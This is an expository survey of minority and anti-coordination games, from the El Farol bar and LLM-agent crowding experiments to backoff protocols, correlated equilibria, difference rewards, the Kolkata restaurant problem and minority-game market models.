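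The prompt gave the agents no goal and did not say that they wanted to go to the bar. Most went anyway, usually after gathering in groups outside. Over ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above the threshold, so the bar was often uncomfortable. But the agents responded to crowding. Those inside chose to stay put 76 per cent of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42 per cent when it was not, and those outside were more likely to wait when it was full. Agents who had been inside longer before the bar filled up were less likely to leave.

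Some agents took on different roles. In one run, an agent repeatedly left the crowded bar and told its neighbours it was making room for others. In a run with different starting positions, several groups discussed the crowding and left together, which made the bar comfortable again. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", the agents no longer gathered beforehand and mostly went in one by one. The agents' behaviour came partly from associations the model had learned in training.

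Takata and colleagues compare the result to people settling for a good enough outcome. Because the agents had no payoffs and may have preferred a crowded bar with good company, the experiment can't show how well they shared the bar by their own standards.

Agents who can't talk may also cooperate if the game rewards it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models competed for network resources in one game and, in another, acted as firms choosing how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rose. When the prompts covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum, the agents tended to cooperate instead of playing a Nash equilibrium. The result depended on the prompt and the model. In the production game, firms cooperate by all limiting output by a similar amount, so copies of the same model can cooperate by behaving alike, but behaving alike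 can't solve a minority game.

### What a better model is worth when others have it too

If copies of a model tend to make the same choice, the best model may stop being the best one to use once enough competitors use it. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that sharing an algorithm can make results worse for the group even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each decision-maker alone.

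In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms can each hire a quarter of the applicants. Half of the applicants are highly productive. Each firm's AI system can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both systems study the same documents, 69 per cent of the people hired are highly productive. If one studies CVs and the other letters, the figure is 73 per cent, because a good applicant with a weak CV still has a chance at the firm that studies letters. Choosing what to study is therefore an anti-coordination game, in which each firm does better if its system studies different documents from the other's.

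Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, worked out how the value of a stronger model changes in a minority game as more agents use it. Suppose that agents running a weaker model lean slightly to one side after each history, choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Agents running a stronger model recognise the lean and choose the opposite side with probability q. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, a weaker agent adds 2ε on average to the side with the lean, and a stronger agent takes away 2q − 1. If a share f of the agents are strong, the average push per agent is

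2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While this is positive, the side that the weaker agents prefer is the crowded one, and the stronger agents tend to win. The push is zero at the critical share

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Above f*, the stronger agents are themselves the crowd. If they all keep using the same rule, each of them now tends to lose.

Chong and colleagues estimated ε and q from games with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger one. They got an ε of 0.039 and a q of 0.737, so

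f* = 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.474) = 0.14

In a group of 11, that is about one and a half agents. The limit is lower for a more reliable model. With q = 1, f* falls to 0.07, which is less than one agent in 11. The limit is higher when the crowd is more predictable, and f* rises to 0.46 with ε = 0.2 and the original q.

The formula doesn't determine what the stronger agents do once there are too many of them. They could keep following one rule, which Chong and colleagues call herding, or they could spread over the two sides and share the remaining gains. The critical share is the same in both cases, but the predicted results above it are opposite.

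The researchers tested this in a pilot experiment with 11 agents, who saw the last three winning sides and their own recent choices and payoffs. Winners gained a point each round and losers lost one, so agents choosing by coin flip would lose about 0.25 points a round on average. The researchers ran each combination of agents two or three times for 100 rounds and analyzed the last 50 rounds of each run.

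| Stronger agents out of 11 | Stronger model's payoff | Weaker model's payoff | Difference | Predicted by herding | Predicted by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

A lone stronger agent did slightly better than the weaker agents, though it still lost points overall. Two or three stronger agents had no advantage, and six did much worse than the weaker agents. The results are close to the herding prediction throughout. When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points a round and volatility was 2.59. When all ran the weaker model, each lost 0.26 points a round and volatility was 1.00, about the same as if they had flipped coins.

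The evidence that the stronger model was exploiting the weaker one is thin. The lone stronger agent's advantage was smaller than its standard error of 0.13, and the weaker agents' lean toward one side was barely distinguishable from no lean. With so little data, the predicted critical share could be anywhere between 0.07 and 0.25. Stronger agents chose the side opposite the lean in 54 per cent of cases, about halfway between the 60 per cent the theory implies and the 50 per cent expected if they ignored the crowd.

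The loss at six agents doesn't depend on exploitation, because six agents that share any reasonably consistent rule form a majority of the 11 players and usually lose. Chong and colleagues calculate a difference of −0.28 for a shared rule unrelated to the crowd. Giving every agent a private random number did not restore the advantage.

### Which models these results cover

| Study | Agents per game | Models |
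|---|---|---|
| Ballestero and colleagues | 2 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller models derived from it (8B, 14B and 70B), Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen3 14B and 32B |
| Sinishaw and colleagues | 2, or 4 to 6 in teams | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Gemma 3 (1B, 4B and 12B), Gemma 4 e4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-R1 14B, Phi-4-Mini |
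| Ezaki and colleagues | 20 or 50 | GPT-5.4-mini, a newer GPT model, Claude Haiku and Gemini models |
| Mori and Johnson | 3 or 4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Johnson | 7, 11 or 15 | GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 160M and 410M, OPT 125M and 350M |
| Takata and colleagues | 20 | GPT-4o |
| Chong and colleagues | 11 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro |

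By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had stronger models than those in the table, and none of these studies tested the leading models. Some of the models they did test were already old when the experiments took place. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo were several generations behind by 2026.

Results are mixed on whether stronger models do better. In the city-naming task, the ten models that write out their reasoning before answering matched their own copies between 11 and 26 per cent of the time, and the other six between 28 and 93 per cent. The two commercial models were also the best at differing in Sinishaw's payoff tables, and switching on reasoning kept GPT-5.4-mini's commuters from settling on one road. But larger models caused more overloads in Mori and Johnson's groups, and Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated worse with its own copies than Flash-Lite did.

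The difference may come from what agents can discover by reasoning in each game. In a one-shot game with many possible answers or an uneven payoff table, agents that reason more can find a rarer answer or a cell that gives each player a role. In a repeated game with two options and a shared record, they can find little except a pattern in the record, and a model that responds to the pattern more consistently makes its copies more alike. That would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse among its own copies, but no experiment has yet tested the same models in both kinds of game with the same number of agents.

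## Ways to break the symmetry without a controller

Identical agents who see the same record tend to make the same choice. A controller could prevent this by telling each agent which option to choose. Without one, agents can toss private coins, respond to a shared random signal, take turns or watch their neighbours. Someone can also change their payoffs. Each remedy needs something that the agents in the original minority game lack, and several work only if a designer has written the rule that every agent follows.

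### Private lotteries

If a bar has room for 60 of 100 people, each person can go with probability 0.6. Attendance then averages 60, as it did in Arthur's simulation. Everyone needs to know the capacity and the number of people, but nothing about past weeks.

The drawback is that attendance varies around the average. More than 60 people turn up in about 46 per cent of weeks. Lowering the probability to 0.5 cuts this to about 2 per cent but leaves 10 places empty on average.

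Whether self-interested people would stick to the lottery depends on their payoffs. If the others go with probability 0.6, someone who goes finds room about half the time. With Bell's payoffs, going and staying home are then both worth about 1.02, so nobody gains by departing from 0.6. If an evening at home were worth only 0.5, going would still be worth about 1.02, and each person would rather go every week. People would be indifferent between the two only when everyone went with a probability of about 0.63, and the bar would then be overcrowded in roughly 73 per cent of weeks. A lottery that matches capacity therefore usually needs a designer who can make the agents follow it, such as the author of their software.

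### Backing off at random

Devices that share a radio channel also rely on private randomness. Two that transmit at once block each other, and the channel is wasted when no device transmits. If N devices each transmit with probability 1/N, exactly one transmits about 37 per cent of the time. This is the highest success rate that ALOHA, a random-access scheme from 1970, can achieve.

Devices do better if they react to collisions. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, analyse a rule under which every device starts by transmitting. After a collision, each device that collided drops out with a set probability and otherwise tries again. Once a device transmits alone, it keeps the channel, and the others hear that it is busy and stay silent. If all the remaining devices drop out together, they notice the silence and start again. With 64 devices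 and a drop-out probability of one half, the number of contenders roughly halves each round, so a contest takes about six rounds. Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected time to find a winner, including restarts, grows only with the logarithm of the number of devices.

The channel is then always in use, but the same device wins it every time. A device that never backs off would win every contest, and once the others have learned to expect collisions, they are better off leaving the channel to it. Cigler and Faltings call this the "bully" strategy and assume their agents are willing to cooperate. To deter bullies, they suggest making each use of the channel cost something.

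Language models given private randomness don't necessarily use it. Chong and colleagues gave each of their 11 agents a private random number. The correlation between the stronger agents' choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but it barely changed when there were three, and the stronger model did not regain its advantage. The simplest way to use the number is to choose one side if it is below 0.5 and the other if it is above. The stronger agents' choices matched this rule in only 58 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

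### A shared random signal

Agents that toss private coins sometimes make the same choice, and a coin that everybody can see avoids this problem. In the earlier example of two firms and a market with room for one, firms that randomise privately earn 0 on average. If Firm 1 instead enters when a public coin lands heads and Firm 2 enters when it lands tails, each earns 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. Neither firm gains by deviating, because a firm that enters out of turn loses 1 and a firm that stays out on its turn gives up 2.

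Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. A device draws one combination of actions from a probability distribution and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by doing something else while the others follow their instructions.

Such a device has to know the game and who is playing. Cigler and Faltings replace it with a signal that has nothing to do with the game, such as a clock or the last digits of a share price. The idea came from Cavagna's finding that minority-game agents coordinate just as well on random histories. The signal takes one of K values each round, and each agent has a table with a row for every value. There are N agents and C channels, and the agents learn as follows:

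1. Each agent starts with a randomly chosen channel in every row.
2. Each round, the agent looks up the row for the current signal. If the row lists a channel, the agent transmits on it. If the row is blank, the agent listens to a random channel.
3. After a collision, the agent blanks the row with a set probability. After a success, it leaves the row alone.
4. An agent that listened to a free channel writes that channel in the row.

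Each signal value has its own backoff contest, which ends with a random group of C winners, so every channel is used. A different group wins for each value, so more agents get a turn.

Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, the square of the average number of wins divided by the average of the squared wins. It is 1 if everyone wins equally often. For this algorithm it is

CK / (CK + N − C)

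The table applies the formula to 64 agents.

| Signal values | Fairness, 1 channel | Fairness, 32 channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 384 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

More values make the outcome fairer because each is a separate draw, and luck evens out over many draws. With one channel and 64 values, an agent wins one value on average, but about 37 per cent of agents win none and never transmit. With 384 values, about 0.2 per cent win none.

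Fairness slows learning because the agents have to settle every value separately. In simulations, learning time grew roughly in proportion to K. A larger table also makes the arrangement more fragile. With 32 agents, one channel and 160 values, agents did no better than random access once each had about a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of restarting with a fresh table. Misreading the signal mattered less, with throughput dropping only when agents misread it about one time in ten.

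Throughput can become unfair when agents join late. In a single-channel system, three quarters of the agents joined one by one after the rest had settled. Newcomers who at first transmitted at every signal value ended up with about 4.5 times the throughput of the oldest members. Those who started cautiously, in proportion to the number of agents already there, got about a fifth as much as the oldest.

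Wang, Wu, Hamdi and Ni built the algorithm into a real wireless network in 2011, using the transmitted data itself as the signal, and got two to three times the throughput of random access. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) gives a more general learning rule for agents who share a random number between 0 and 1. Each agent divides this range into equal parts and assigns an action to each. The rule leads most of the time to an efficient coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a correlated equilibrium and requires only that no player gains by committing in advance to one action and ignoring the signal.

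The agents still depend on a designer, who has to give all of them the same learning rule and the same signal to watch, even though the signal doesn't direct anybody. Cigler and Faltings tested two general-purpose learning algorithms that lead to correlated equilibria in theory, but neither produced fair sharing by itself, because both always ended with the same C agents holding the channels.

### Taking turns

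Taking turns on the winning side of a minority game is as efficient and stable as having permanent winners, and it is fairer. However, every player has to know the schedule.

*A folk theorem for minority games*, by Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini, describes what else patient players can sustain. Folk theorems show that repeating a game makes many more outcomes stable, because players can punish departures later. In this game, players learn only which side had the majority. With 2n + 1 players, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for every set of average payoffs in which each player gets between 0 and 1 and the total is at most n. These equilibria include fair rotation and permanent winners, and also one in which all the players choose the same side in almost every round and average a payoff of zero.

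The last of these is hard to sustain, because a player who switches to the empty side wins and nobody can tell. *Discounted and Finitely Repeated Minority Games with Public Signals* (2007), by the same three researchers, shows how to punish a cheat without identifying one. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat are all meant to go left. Cat always does, while Ann and Bob each go right with a small probability. If the right is ever announced as the majority side, everybody repeats their last choice forever. This can happen only if Ann and Bob both went right, so they then lose every round. If Ann cheats by going right every time, she wins until Bob also goes right, and then she is stuck on the losing side.

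The punishment depends on players remembering their own choices. If three players react only to the public record, their average payoffs can only be mixtures of the single-round equilibrium payoffs, and the lowest total they can sustain is what they would get by flipping coins.

The theorem shows that self-interested players can take turns fairly, but it doesn't predict that they will, since wasteful and unequal outcomes are equally stable. None of the groups in Duffy and Hopkins's market-entry experiment took turns, although doing so would have paid more than any other arrangement.

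### Watching the neighbours

Cavagna's agents with separate histories did only as well as agents choosing at random, although agents who see different information should be less likely to move together. Researchers have looked for something between shared and separate information by letting agents watch their neighbours in a network.

In *Effects of substrate network topologies on competition dynamics*, each agent copies its highest-scoring neighbour, or uses its own best strategy if no neighbour is ahead. Leaders and followers emerge over time. This recreates the crowds, because a leader's followers all move together. If 101 agents choose by coin flip, except for ten who copy an eleventh, the variance of the imbalance is 90 + 11² = 211. Volatility is then 2.1, about double the random-choice benchmark.

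In *Minority game with local interactions due to the presence of herding behavior*, Cajueiro and De Camargo also found that the population coordinated less well than in the standard game when some agents imitated neighbours they believed to be better informed. On some networks, volatility fell steadily as memory grew, so there was no longer a best memory length. Agents in *Minority Game With Peer Pressure* use both the public record and information from neighbours, and the crowd-anticrowd theory does not predict how well they coordinate.

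### Paying agents for their effect on the group

Another remedy changes the agents' rewards but not how they learn. Suppose five people share a bar with room for three. An evening at the bar is worth 2 if at most three people go and 0 if more do, and an evening at home is worth 1. The group total is the sum of all five payoffs, and a person's marginal contribution is that total minus what it would be if the person did not exist.

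| People at the bar | Group total | A customer's own evening | A customer's marginal contribution | Marginal contribution of someone at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

When four people go, only the one at home gets a payoff, so the total is 1. Without one of the four, the other three would have a good evening and the total would be 7. Each of the four therefore has a marginal contribution of 1 − 7 = −6.

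If one of the four stays home instead, the group total rises from 1 to 8, and that person's marginal contribution rises from −6 to 1. These two quantities always change by the same amount, because the total without the person doesn't depend on what the person does. Agents who increase their marginal contribution therefore also increase the group total. The own-impact correction also accounts for an agent's effect on the total, but only as far as it changes the agent's own payoff.

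Rewarding every agent with the group total gives the same incentive as rewarding each with its own marginal contribution, but the group total is harder to learn from. An agent that stays home has a marginal contribution of 1 whatever the others do, while the group total can be anything from 1 to 8 depending on their choices.

If the five sort themselves into three who go and two who stay, the total is 8 under either kind of reward. If they keep randomising, the kind of reward changes the average total. When each person is rewarded only for their own evening, each goes with a probability of about 0.61, and the total averages 5, the same as if all five stayed home. Rewarding each person for their marginal contribution to the total lowers the probability to 0.36 and raises the average total to 6.3, the most that five people with the same probability can get.

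In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested these rewards on 168 agents who each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors was worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group, which peaks at about 2.2 when six people come. Each agent estimated the reward for each night and usually picked the night with the highest estimate, experimenting less over time. The table shows typical results after 2,000 weeks.

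| Each agent's reward | Attendance | Group total per week |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | About 24 every night | 3.25 |
| The group total | Between the other two | 6.01 |
| Its marginal contribution | 6 on six nights, 132 on the other | 13.05 |

Agents who get an equal share of their night's value always gain by moving to an emptier night, so they spread out evenly and crowd all seven nights. When agents are rewarded for their marginal contributions, an agent who joins a night that already has six people loses about 0.03, because the extra person slightly lowers that night's value. An agent who joins the 131 others on the packed night loses practically nothing, so the surplus agents stay there. Agents rewarded with the group total also reached the best outcome eventually, but this took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with marginal contributions.

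The result is efficient but very unfair, because 132 of the 168 agents have a worthless evening. The reward depends only on the total, so agents gain nothing by sharing out the good evenings.

An agent in this game can calculate its marginal contribution from just the attendance on its own night and the formula for the night's value. This is harder in other settings. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019), which calls this contribution the difference reward, identifies the total without the agent as the difficult part, though agents can sometimes estimate it. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that the group's reward alone is not enough to determine an agent's contribution. Suppose that two agents each choose 0 or 1 by coin flip, and that the group's reward is the first agent's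 choice in one system and the second agent's choice in another. The reward is a coin flip in both systems, but the first agent affects it only in the first.

Of these remedies, changing the rewards gives a designer the most power. Wolpert and colleagues write in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the designer can set the agents' entire "psychology". But somebody has to define the group total and make the agents pursue it, since a real customer would not choose to score a crowded evening as −6.

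A price can have the same effect on people who keep their own preferences. In the five-person example, charging each customer 6 when exactly four come, and nothing otherwise, would make each person's payoff equal their marginal contribution. Polenakis and colleagues propose a bar that learns to set prices, raising them when it expects a crowd and offering discounts when it expects a quiet night. The price only moves money between the bar and its customers, so it doesn't change their total welfare directly, but it can bring attendance closer to the best level. But the bar wants profit, and if it has market power it may charge so much that too few people come. The proposal is a framework, with no simulations, data or proof that the prices and the customers' behaviour would settle down.

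### Many options: the Kolkata restaurants

With many options, agents must find empty options as well as avoid crowded ones. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) introduced a game based on the cheap lunch places that once served Kolkata's day labourers. N customers choose among N restaurants, and each restaurant can serve one person a day. If several customers arrive at the same restaurant, it serves one at random and the others miss lunch.

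If everybody chooses at random, each restaurant stays empty with a probability of about 1/e, or 37 per cent, so about 63 per cent of customers eat. *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) and *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* (Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti, 2023) compare random choice with other rules.

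| Rule | Customers served | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid every restaurant that had customers yesterday | 46% | |
| Favour better restaurants in proportion to their rank | 58% | |
| Choose at random | 63% | None |
| Return with probability 1/n, where n is yesterday's crowd there, or else try another at random | 80% | Under 10 days |
| The same, but whoever got lunch always returns | 100% | About 2.7 × N days |
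| A dictator assigns the restaurants | 100% | None |

Avoiding yesterday's crowds backfires because all the customers go to the restaurants that were empty. The 1/n rule works better because a customer who was alone stays put, and a crowded restaurant keeps about one of its customers on average. If customers who got lunch always return, every restaurant in use keeps at least one customer, so the number in use never falls. The last hungry customers still have to find the last free restaurants by chance, which takes about 270 days for 100 customers and 17,000 days for 6,400. Biswas and colleagues conclude that if customers remember only yesterday's crowd, the time needed for everyone to get lunch grows with the city, and that 80 per cent may be the most who can get lunch within about ten days.

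If some restaurants are better than others, fairness requires customers to take turns at them as well as everyone being served. Ghosh and colleagues describe a rule that achieves both. A customer who was served moves up one rank the next evening, or from the best restaurant to the worst, and a customer who was not served returns to the same restaurant. Within N evenings, the customers settle into a rotation in which everyone eats every evening and takes turns at every restaurant. But a short-sighted customer who had just eaten at the best restaurant would refuse to go to the worst.

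The 80 per cent rule has a similar weakness. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that under this rule about a fifth of the restaurants have no customers on a given day, three fifths have one and a fifth have two. On these figures, someone who shared a restaurant yesterday has about a 69 per cent chance of eating if they return for certain and a 57 per cent chance if they try elsewhere, so each customer would do better never to leave. If everyone stayed, nobody would ever find the empty restaurants, and the share of customers who eat would remain at the first day's 63 per cent.

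## How the minority rule becomes a model of a market

According to *Minority Games and stylized facts*, by Challet, Marsili and Zhang, the original subject of Challet and Zhang's game was competing, adaptive agents in general. Most papers on the game, however, give financial markets as their motivation. In these papers the two sides are buying and selling, and the imbalance A is the excess of buyers over sellers. The usual justification is that when most traders want to buy, the price is high and sellers get the better deal. *Instability and Information* (2015) raises the obvious objection: "High or low with respect to what?"

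### From price changes to payoffs

De Martino and Marsili compare the price with the one that the trader expects next. Suppose that N traders place orders at the same time. Each buyer spends 1 euro, and each seller offers shares that were worth 1 euro at the last price. The new price is the one at which the buyers' money exactly pays for the shares on offer:

new price = old price × (N + A)/(N − A)

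If 53 of 101 traders buy and 48 sell, A is +5 and a price of 100 euros rises to 110.42. For small imbalances, the relative price change is about 2A/N, so it is roughly proportional to excess demand.

Whether the buyers did well depends on what happens to the price afterwards, which nobody knows yet. Each trader has a belief about it:

expected next price = new price − ψ × (new price − old price)

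A trader with a positive ψ (psi) is a contrarian, who expects part of the last move to reverse. A trader with a negative ψ is a trend-follower, who expects it to continue. After the rise from 100 to 110.42, their expectations per euro traded are:

| Belief | Expected next price | Expected return for a buyer | Expected return for a seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the rise will reverse (ψ = 0.5) | 105.21 | −4.7% | +5.2% |
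| The price will rise by half as much again (ψ = −0.5) | 115.63 | +4.7% | −5.2% |

In general, a trader who chose a (+1 for buying, −1 for selling) expects a return of

−2ψ × a·A/(N + a·A)

When A is small compared with N, this is proportional to −a·A for a contrarian, the payoff of the minority game. For a trend-follower it is proportional to +a·A, so trend-followers play a majority game, in which the larger side wins. The same trade can therefore succeed for one trader and fail for another, depending on what each believes about the next price.

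### Whose expectations come true

De Martino and Marsili mixed contrarians and trend-followers in the game without history. Contrarians move their leanings against the last imbalance, as all agents did before, and trend-followers move theirs with it. Trend-followers therefore cancel some of the contrarians' reaction. If a fraction f of the agents follow trends and everyone starts undecided, the population behaves as if its learning rate were Γ(1 − 2f) instead of Γ, and balance is stable as long as Γ is below 2/(1 − 2f).

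At Γ = 2.5, contrarians alone keep swinging from side to side. Adding trend-followers changes this:

| Trend-followers | What the agents do | Successive price changes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Most switch sides every round | Nearly always reverse |
| 10% to 50% | Stay close to an even split | Tend to reverse, but less so as trend-followers increase |
| Over 50% | Trend-followers all take one side, contrarians the other | Continue in the same direction |

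A modest number of trend-followers therefore calms the market. But if they make up 60 per cent, they may all buy in every round while all the contrarians sell, so that A stays at 0.2N and the price keeps rising. The contrarians keep expecting a reversal that never comes. Whichever type is in the majority sees its expectations confirmed, except in the middle range, where the swings are small.

The full game with strategy tables behaves similarly. Contrarians reduce predictability, H, as in the exact solution, while trend-followers increase it. As the proportion of trend-followers grows, the market remains predictable down to lower values of alpha, and when that proportion reaches one half, the unpredictable phase disappears. *Statistical mechanics of the mixed majority-minority game with random external information* introduced this version to study competition between imitators and anti-imitators.

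Real traders also change their minds about whether to follow a trend. In another model that De Martino and Marsili describe, everybody follows the trend while the imbalance A is small and bets against it once A is large. A strategy that prescribes action a gains a × (A − kA³), with A measured in units of √N, so the switch happens at an imbalance of 1/√k. When alpha is large, the market changes from majority to minority behaviour at a k of about 0.37 in simulations, close to the theoretical estimate of 1/3. When alpha is small, periods of disorderly trading alternate with trends that can last a long time before they collapse.

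### The closing trade

All these payoffs are for a single trade, but a trader who buys a share profits only by selling it later at a higher price. De Martino and Marsili acknowledge that the payoff of one transaction means little unless it is part of a round trip, and call the minority game "a rather crude approximation" in this respect.

Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, therefore changed the payoff. An order placed in round t goes through at the price that round t's imbalance produces, and then gains or loses value with the next price change, which depends on the imbalance in round t + 1. The payoff of their dollar game is

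a(t) × A(t + 1)

The following table compares it with the minority payoff when buyers outnumber sellers by 5 in the current round.

| Next imbalance | Trader's choice | Minority payoff | Dollar payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | Buy | −5 | −7 |
| −7 | Sell | +5 | +7 |
| +7 | Buy | −5 | +7 |
| +7 | Sell | +5 | −7 |

The two payoffs have the same sign when the price reverses and opposite signs when it continues in the same direction. A good trader wants to be in the minority at a peak or a trough and in the majority at all other times. In a simulated minority game with 501 agents, Andersen and Sornette tracked the wealth that the agents with the best and worst minority scores would have accumulated by trading. The agent with the best score did consistently badly, and the agent with the worst score did relatively well.

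The dollar game produces bubbles easily. Andersen and Sornette added a market-maker, a dealer who takes the other side of the agents' net trade. When the agents could open a new position in every round, the price either shot up without limit or fell to zero within tens or hundreds of rounds, at every setting tried. If most agents keep buying, the price keeps rising, which rewards them and encourages them to continue. They all gain at the market-maker's expense. Andersen and Sornette compare this "stubborn majority" to the speculation before the 1929 crash and during the dot-com boom.

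They then limited each agent to one share, held or owed, so that agents moved the price directly only when they changed their decisions. The resulting price series looked much like real ones. Among 101 agents with five strategies each, those with a memory of 1 always beat the market-maker, while those with a memory of 11 always lost to it. With long memories, there are too many histories for the agents' strategies to align.

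Minority dynamics can arise even when the payoff does not reward the minority. *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model* starts from a delayed majority payoff, which is uninteresting by itself. If each trader also has a personal expectation of the price and stays out of the market when that conflicts with its strategy, the market behaves like a minority game over a range of settings with memories above 6. According to *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets*, dollar-type games alternate between minority and majority phases, with the majority phases more common. The minority game is therefore best understood as a model of a market in which most traders expect reversals, and is a poor model of a bubble.

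### Who pays the speculators

In such a market, volatility measures the size of price swings, and H measures how much predictability traders have left unexploited. Economists call a market efficient when available information no longer helps predict prices, which corresponds to H = 0.

Traders erase a pattern by exploiting it. With 64 possible histories and two strategies per trader, 101 traders leave some predictability, but about 190 leave none, because alpha has then fallen to its critical value. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet, Chessa and colleagues argue that real markets should end up near this critical point. While there are few traders, profitable patterns attract more, who exploit the patterns until they are barely detectable. After that, new traders can only make the swings larger.

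However, the minority game is negative-sum, so a market made up only of such traders gives them little reason to join. In *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, Challet, Marsili and Zhang calculated that a newcomer's average gain from a randomly drawn strategy, before the newcomer's own effect on the price, is normally distributed around zero with variance H/P, where P is the number of histories. The newcomer's own order then reduces this gain by 1. Without other kinds of trader, H/P is at most about 0.1, so a profitable strategy has to lie more than three standard deviations above the average. The newcomer would need over 750 strategies to expect to find one.

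The missing participants are those who trade for reasons outside the market, such as a manufacturer that needs foreign currency to pay its suppliers. Challet and colleagues call them producers. A producer has one strategy and follows it whatever its score. Speculators, the adaptive agents of the ordinary game, profit from the patterns that producers create. When there are as many producers as histories and no speculators, H/P is 1, and a newcomer who sticks to the best of four random strategies can expect a small profit.

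The table applies the formulas of Challet and colleagues to a market with 64 histories and 256 producers. Each speculator has two strategies that are exact opposites, and payoffs are −a·A per round.

| Speculators | Average payoff of a producer | Average payoff of a speculator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | – |
| 16 | −0.91 | +0.49 |
| 64 | −0.65 | +0.36 |
| 128 | −0.34 | +0.14 |
| 192 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
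| 212 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

Producers lose because their own orders move the price against them. In the model, each producer loses 1/(1 + χ) per round, where χ (chi) measures how strongly speculators respond to a small bias in the imbalance. Speculators take the other side of producers' orders, which offsets part of the orders' effect on the price. Adding speculators therefore reduces producers' losses until they reach zero at the critical point, where χ becomes infinite.

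Speculators also gain from having more producers, but they compete with one another. In this market, they stop making money on average at about 163 speculators, well before they have removed all the predictability. Their average payoff can be positive only if there are more than about 1.87 producers per history, or 120 producers for 64 histories. With fewer producers, some speculators who have frozen on a good strategy may still profit, but speculators as a group lose. In this symbiosis, producers pay speculators for a service, which they can afford because their income comes from outside the market.

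Noise traders, who choose at random, hardly change anyone's average payoff in this version, but they increase the swings. In the crowded regime they lower volatility per trader, because random choices add up to a steadier total than the choices of a crowd acting together.

### When traders can stay out

In the games so far, everybody trades in every round, however much they lose. The distribution of price changes is then a bell curve or, when crowds form, has several separate peaks. Real markets have many more large price changes than a bell curve would produce, and these cluster in turbulent periods separated by calm ones. Economists call these regularities stylised facts. To reproduce them, the minority game needs a trading volume that varies.

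Challet and Marsili, in *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model*, achieved this by letting speculators stay out. Each speculator has only one strategy and trades only while its score is above zero:

new score = old score − a·A − ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the return a speculator requires from trading, for example because the money could earn interest in a bank instead. Producers trade in every round.

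The outcome depends on ε and on the numbers of speculators and producers per history. With one producer per history, the market becomes unpredictable at ε = 0 once there are more than about 4.15 speculators per history. If ε is slightly positive, most additional speculators stay out and the number of active ones levels off. If ε is slightly negative, they all enter and the swings grow. Large price moves are most common when ε is close to zero and there are many speculators.

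Challet and Marsili used a tail exponent, β, to measure how common large moves are. If β is 3, a move twice as large is 2³ = 8 times rarer. On a bell curve, doubling a move from two to four standard deviations makes it about 700 times rarer. The table gives exponents from simulations with one producer per history, including some that De Martino and Marsili report.

| Speculators per history | ε | Tail exponent β | A move twice as large is rarer by a factor of |
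|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 9 |
| *Real markets* | | *2 to 4* | *4 to 16* |

The first row describes a market of about 566 speculators, 28 producers and 28 histories. Its exponent is close to the value of about 3 that Challet and Marsili consider realistic. With ten times as many speculators per history, extreme moves are far too common.

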